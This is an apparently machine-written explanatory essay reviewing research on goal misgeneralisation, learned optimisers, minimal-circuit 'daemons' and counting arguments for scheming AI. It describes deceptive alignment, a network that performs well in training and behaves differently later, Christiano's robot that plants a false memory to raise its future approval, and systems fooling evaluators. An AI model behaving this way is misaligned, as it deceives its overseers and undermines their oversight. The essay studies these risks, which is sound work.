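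where $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of each reward function. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the intended reward is low in the test and, on average, this probability is higher than the one the device explanation gives.

The researchers calculated both probabilities for paths on a small grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be was about eight million times as probable under the agent explanation. Another system had memorised one route and behaved randomly when it started somewhere else. The calculation gave it only a 7 per cent chance of being an agent. The method quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and its results depend on which reward functions and devices the researchers include.

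In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) give a definition that applies to any kind of learning. They say a system has a goal if people can view its behaviour as performing some task well. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the system could do the intended task in a new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, but its behaviour fits a different task. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to have a desire.

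In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert bot. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the negative reward it was accumulating. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. This was a failure of capability, and it was less harmful than competently following the wrong bot.

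Another agent was meant to collect apples and to pick up shields only while monsters were around. It trained on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen levels without monsters and did not make this mistake.

An agent's own progress can also change the conditions it faces. In a third game, an agent learned to chop down trees that grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to cut fewer.

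Their definition also covers language models. The researchers gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples in which it had to request the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it output "What's 6?" This output fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering, but it could equally be an imitation of the examples' format.

This breadth makes the definition useful for spotting failures, but the definition does not settle whether the network contains a goal. The cow-and-camel unit arguably meets it too, since the unit sorts photographs well by background and a little more training could make it use shape.

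### Moving the cheese on purpose

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied how common informative levels must be for training to teach the right goal. They used a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. They call a maze "distinguishing" if going to the corner can make the mouse miss the cheese.

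Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing mazes in training and $\beta$ their share in use. With returns between 0 and 1, let $\varepsilon$ be the training tolerance, meaning how far below the best possible average return training may stop. Finally, suppose that pursuing the wrong goal can cost more than $C$ in each distinguishing maze. Their Theorem 1 says that if

$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then training may return a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that perfectly pursues the wrong goal in use and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best true return.

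Suppose 0.5 per cent of training mazes are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.01. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.005 on average, so training may accept it. If 90 per cent of mazes in use are distinguishing and $C$ is 0.8, the same mouse loses more than 0.72. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is, because it leaves out inductive bias.

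Their proposed remedy replaces the average with the worst case. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a maze $\theta$ is the gap between the best possible return there and the return that the policy gets. An adversary picks the mazes with the most regret, and training looks for the policy that does best against it:

$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \left[\, \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta) \right]$$

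where $V$ is the expected return. Theorem 2 says that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best true return in use, whatever mix of mazes it meets there. In the basic version, the policy can see which maze it is in, so some policy has no regret anywhere. Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of that one has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze. The mouse that always goes to the corner fails this test, because the adversary only has to move the cheese.

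Using regret rather than low reward matters because some mazes have no solution. An adversary that minimizes reward could fill the training set with impossible mazes. Every policy has zero regret in those mazes, so an adversary that maximizes regret would not select them.

The team tested these ideas in three grid games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels, agents needed a share of about 10 per cent to succeed in two of the games and about 1 per cent in the third. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1 per cent. Agents trained with the strongest adversary, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible return in each, were robust in all three games at every tested share above zero.

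Developers rarely know the best possible return, and their estimates of it can be badly wrong. One method estimated it as the highest return the agent had earned so far in each level. In the game with keys and chests, agents seldom earned much by chance in distinguishing levels, so the estimates were too low. Training with an adversary that combined these estimates with editing did worse than ordinary training.

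If no training level is distinguishing, the adversary can help only if its edits can create one. The method also needs a correct reward in rare levels, which the vault's designers would not have after an undetectable theft. *CoinRun* tested an agent that kept learning in the new levels without reward information, using an approach based on ACE, a method for learning several concepts. In one level where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end, the ACE agent went back for the coin.

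### What an inner goal would require

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues ask when a trained network will itself be an optimiser, and how its objective will differ from the loss it was trained on. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that they call a system an optimiser if it internally searches through possibilities according to some objective.

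Training might favour a network that searches for actions that meet an objective, because a short procedure for finding good actions can replace a long list of responses. Such a network could be especially dangerous because it might find effective plans for its objective, whatever that is, in situations that training never covered. In the worst case, called deceptive alignment, the network performs well in training only because this helps it get selected, and behaves differently later.

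Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate learned optimisers. A rule such as "move right and jump over anything in the way" could produce much of the CoinRun behaviour without comparing plans.

Searching requires enough computation to represent and compare several options. Pursuing something over time also requires memory, or inputs that record the progress so far. The system's outputs must also affect its later inputs, or it has nothing to steer. The cow-and-camel unit computes one weighted sum, compares no options and stores nothing between photographs. A farmer might move the cows because of its outputs, but nothing in the unit represents that effect.

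A large network can do much more in one pass, even if it only outputs a label. A chess program that maps each position to a legal move is also a classifier, and choosing a good move can require looking ahead.

### Plans inside trained networks

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the separate search program it normally runs with. In positions with a single clear line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy. Interfering with activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. One pass through a network can therefore include some look-ahead.

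In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) report finding plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent's activations represented where it would move and where it would push the boxes, and changing these activations changed what it did. The agent also performed better when given extra computation before acting, as one would expect if it was improving a plan.

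Language models can also plan over short distances. Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented possible rhyming words before it began writing a line of verse. When the researchers suppressed the feature for "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

These networks were planning towards a checkmate, a solved puzzle or a rhyme, which their designers or users wanted. The maze experiments are more closely related to unintended goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a mouse that Langosco's team had trained with cheese near the upper right corner. They found eleven channels in the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the mouse to other places by changing them. The network apparently had one tendency to approach cheese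 and another to approach the corner, and which one it followed depended on the situation. This is evidence that the network has parts that work somewhat like goals, but not that it searches for ways to achieve them.

### A classifier with a memory

Paul Christiano's *Optimization and goals*, an essay on Arbital, describes how a system could acquire a goal even though the part that acts is only a classifier. The designers want a robot to take whichever action people would approve of at that moment, without making long-term plans. At each step, the robot has a memory $s_t$ and receives an observation $x_t$. It then computes

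$$a_t = A(s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = S(s_t, x_t)$$

$A$ labels the memory with one of two actions, and $S$ updates the memory. Training adjusts both to maximise the total approval $\sum_t r_t(a_t)$, where $r_t(a)$ is how much people approve of action $a$ at step $t$.

$A$ cannot consider the future, but $S$ must, because a fact that is useless now may be needed in an hour. When memory can't hold everything, a good $S$ keeps whatever will lead to the most approval later. Christiano expects that with enough training, $S$'s simple habits will converge on rational choices about what to remember.

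Training uses recorded observations, so a different memory cannot change what happens next. In use, the memory changes the robot's actions, which change its later observations. Christiano imagines that $S$ learns about this effect and stores a false memory that the user asked the robot to write down some fact. If obeying the false memory lowers approval by one point in each of three rounds, but having the note raises it by a tenth of a point in each of the next hundred, total approval rises by seven points. A memory chosen to maximise later approval would therefore include the false request. In a deliberately extreme version, the false request is to build another AI that will maximise the robot's future approval.

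The example works only if $S$ is a general reasoner that can exploit a relationship it did not see in training. If $S$ has only learned habits such as "remember where people put their keys", it will not invent requests. Christiano offers no experiment and says it is unclear whether goal-directed behaviour would appear before or after human-level performance.

The essay considers several remedies. Training could reward $S$ only for making its memory useful at the next step, but then the robot might forget facts it needs later. People could approve each change to the memory, but they would have to work out how the robot should store its knowledge. Designers could also assume that any sufficiently capable system has goals and plan accordingly, though Christiano thinks it is too early to give up on systems without goals.

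### The smallest circuit that does the job

A goal that nobody asked for seems to require extra parts, so designers could perhaps prevent it by making the model as small as possible. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asks whether the smallest circuit (a network of simple logic gates) that solves a problem can contain a "daemon", his word for a part with aims of its own. A daemon might predict well because good predictors survive selection, then give false predictions when that would serve its aims better.

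Christiano suspects that the smallest circuit has no daemon. If part of a circuit computes whether the circuit should predict well, and the answer is yes, a designer could replace that part with a fixed "yes". The new circuit would be smaller, and the answer could never change to "no".

This is hard to turn into a proof, partly because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon. The daemon's calculations could also be so mixed up with the useful ones that no efficient procedure could separate them. Christiano doesn't think the question matters much in itself, because nearly all realistic training favours simple rules rather than small amounts of computation, but he hopes answering it will produce ideas for harder problems.

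Hubinger proposed a counterexample in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), in which a circuit has to solve many problems of the form "classify this image using these training examples". For a few problems, the smallest circuit might store the answers. If each stored answer takes 1,000 gates and a general learning procedure takes a million, the learning procedure is smaller once there are more than 1,000 problems.

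The circuit then trains a new model for each problem. The smallest circuit for finding models need not find the smallest models, so a model it finds could contain a daemon even if the rest of the circuit does not. Hubinger concludes that penalising computation can't be a complete solution, although it might be part of one.

One commenter doubted that the smallest circuit would learn anything, since it could contain good rules for each kind of problem from the start. Hubinger replied that for some large families of problems, such as finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve, it is hard to do better than a general search. Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the meaning of "deceptive". It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single combined task also misbehaves. It is still unknown whether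 such a set exists.

Readers of Christiano's question suggested other counterexamples. The smallest circuit that predicts a person may have to include some of that person's reasoning about goals. A small circuit built to leave as many descendants as people do would probably seek food and friends directly, without working out each time how they help, and would keep seeking them even where they no longer led to descendants. Similarly, in CoinRun, a circuit that runs right can be smaller than one that also has to recognise coins, so selecting for small circuits could remove a scheming part and still leave the wrong goal.

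### Loss functions and goals

People often describe a trained network as trying to minimise its loss. A comment thread under the essay *Will capabilities generalise more* examines this idea using a digit classifier. One commenter imagined a function that correctly labels every 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image as a digit from 0 to 9, or as X if it is anything else. The commenter said that this function captures what they want from a digit classifier, and that a loss based on a sample of its labels captures it imperfectly.

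The other commenter replied that a loss function supplies updates to a network and is a different kind of thing from a desire, though the commenter did not know what kind of thing a desire is. On this view, a digit classifier with very low loss has received many useful corrections, but does not necessarily have low loss as its aim.

Alex Turner develops the same position in the essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). Turner compares a loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat is useful even though the trainer doesn't ultimately want lifted paws.

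Turner criticises a two-step plan for safe AI, in which designers write an objective that captures what they want, then train a system to care only about that objective. Turner argues that such a system would look for errors in the objective. For example, a system that cared about an evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds a plan would produce would have a reason to fool the evaluator, while a system that cared about diamonds would not. Turner also points out that people learn from rewards in the brain without making those rewards their only aim, as when a soldier gives up future reward by dying to save friends.

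Elsewhere in the comments, someone objected that strong enough training should produce a system that pursues positive feedback, since such a system would receive the most. Turner disagreed and again cited people as a counterexample. Another commenter argued that developers always rely on some feedback to notice problems, and that this feedback can mislead them even if the AI never pursues it.

The coin experiments fit Turner's account well, because a reward for coins produced agents that ran to the right. They also fit the concern that a learned optimiser's objective may differ from its training reward. The two views differ mainly on what to do next. Turner would study how training shapes a network's motives rather than search for a perfect objective, but he says that controlling how those motives generalise is the central unsolved problem.

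### Counting hidden goals

Some researchers argue that hidden goals are likely simply because so many are possible. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines this argument for advanced systems that understand their training and can plan. The argument is that almost any long-term goal could give such a system a reason to perform well until it had more power, while far fewer goals would lead it to perform well for the reasons its designers intended. Carlsmith does not treat the count as decisive, but he estimates a probability of about 25 per cent that ordinary training of sufficiently advanced, goal-directed AIs would produce scheming.

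Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope responded in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalise, since most rules that fit the training data fail on new data. They also objected to picturing a network as a planner with a separate slot that training fills with one of many possible goals.

The objection defeats an argument that counts every possible goal equally. A better version would weight each goal by how readily training finds it. Suppose a system becomes half as likely with each extra bit in its description, and there are a million scheming systems and one intended system. Together, the scheming systems are about a thousand times as likely as the intended one if each takes 10 more bits to describe, but only about a thousandth as likely if each takes 30 more.

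Nobody knows the corresponding numbers for a real network, or whether description length is the right measure. In a system that only labels photographs, a hidden long-term goal would take extra computation without lowering the loss. That extra computation is easier to offset in an agent that already has to plan and remember, because the same machinery also increases its reward.
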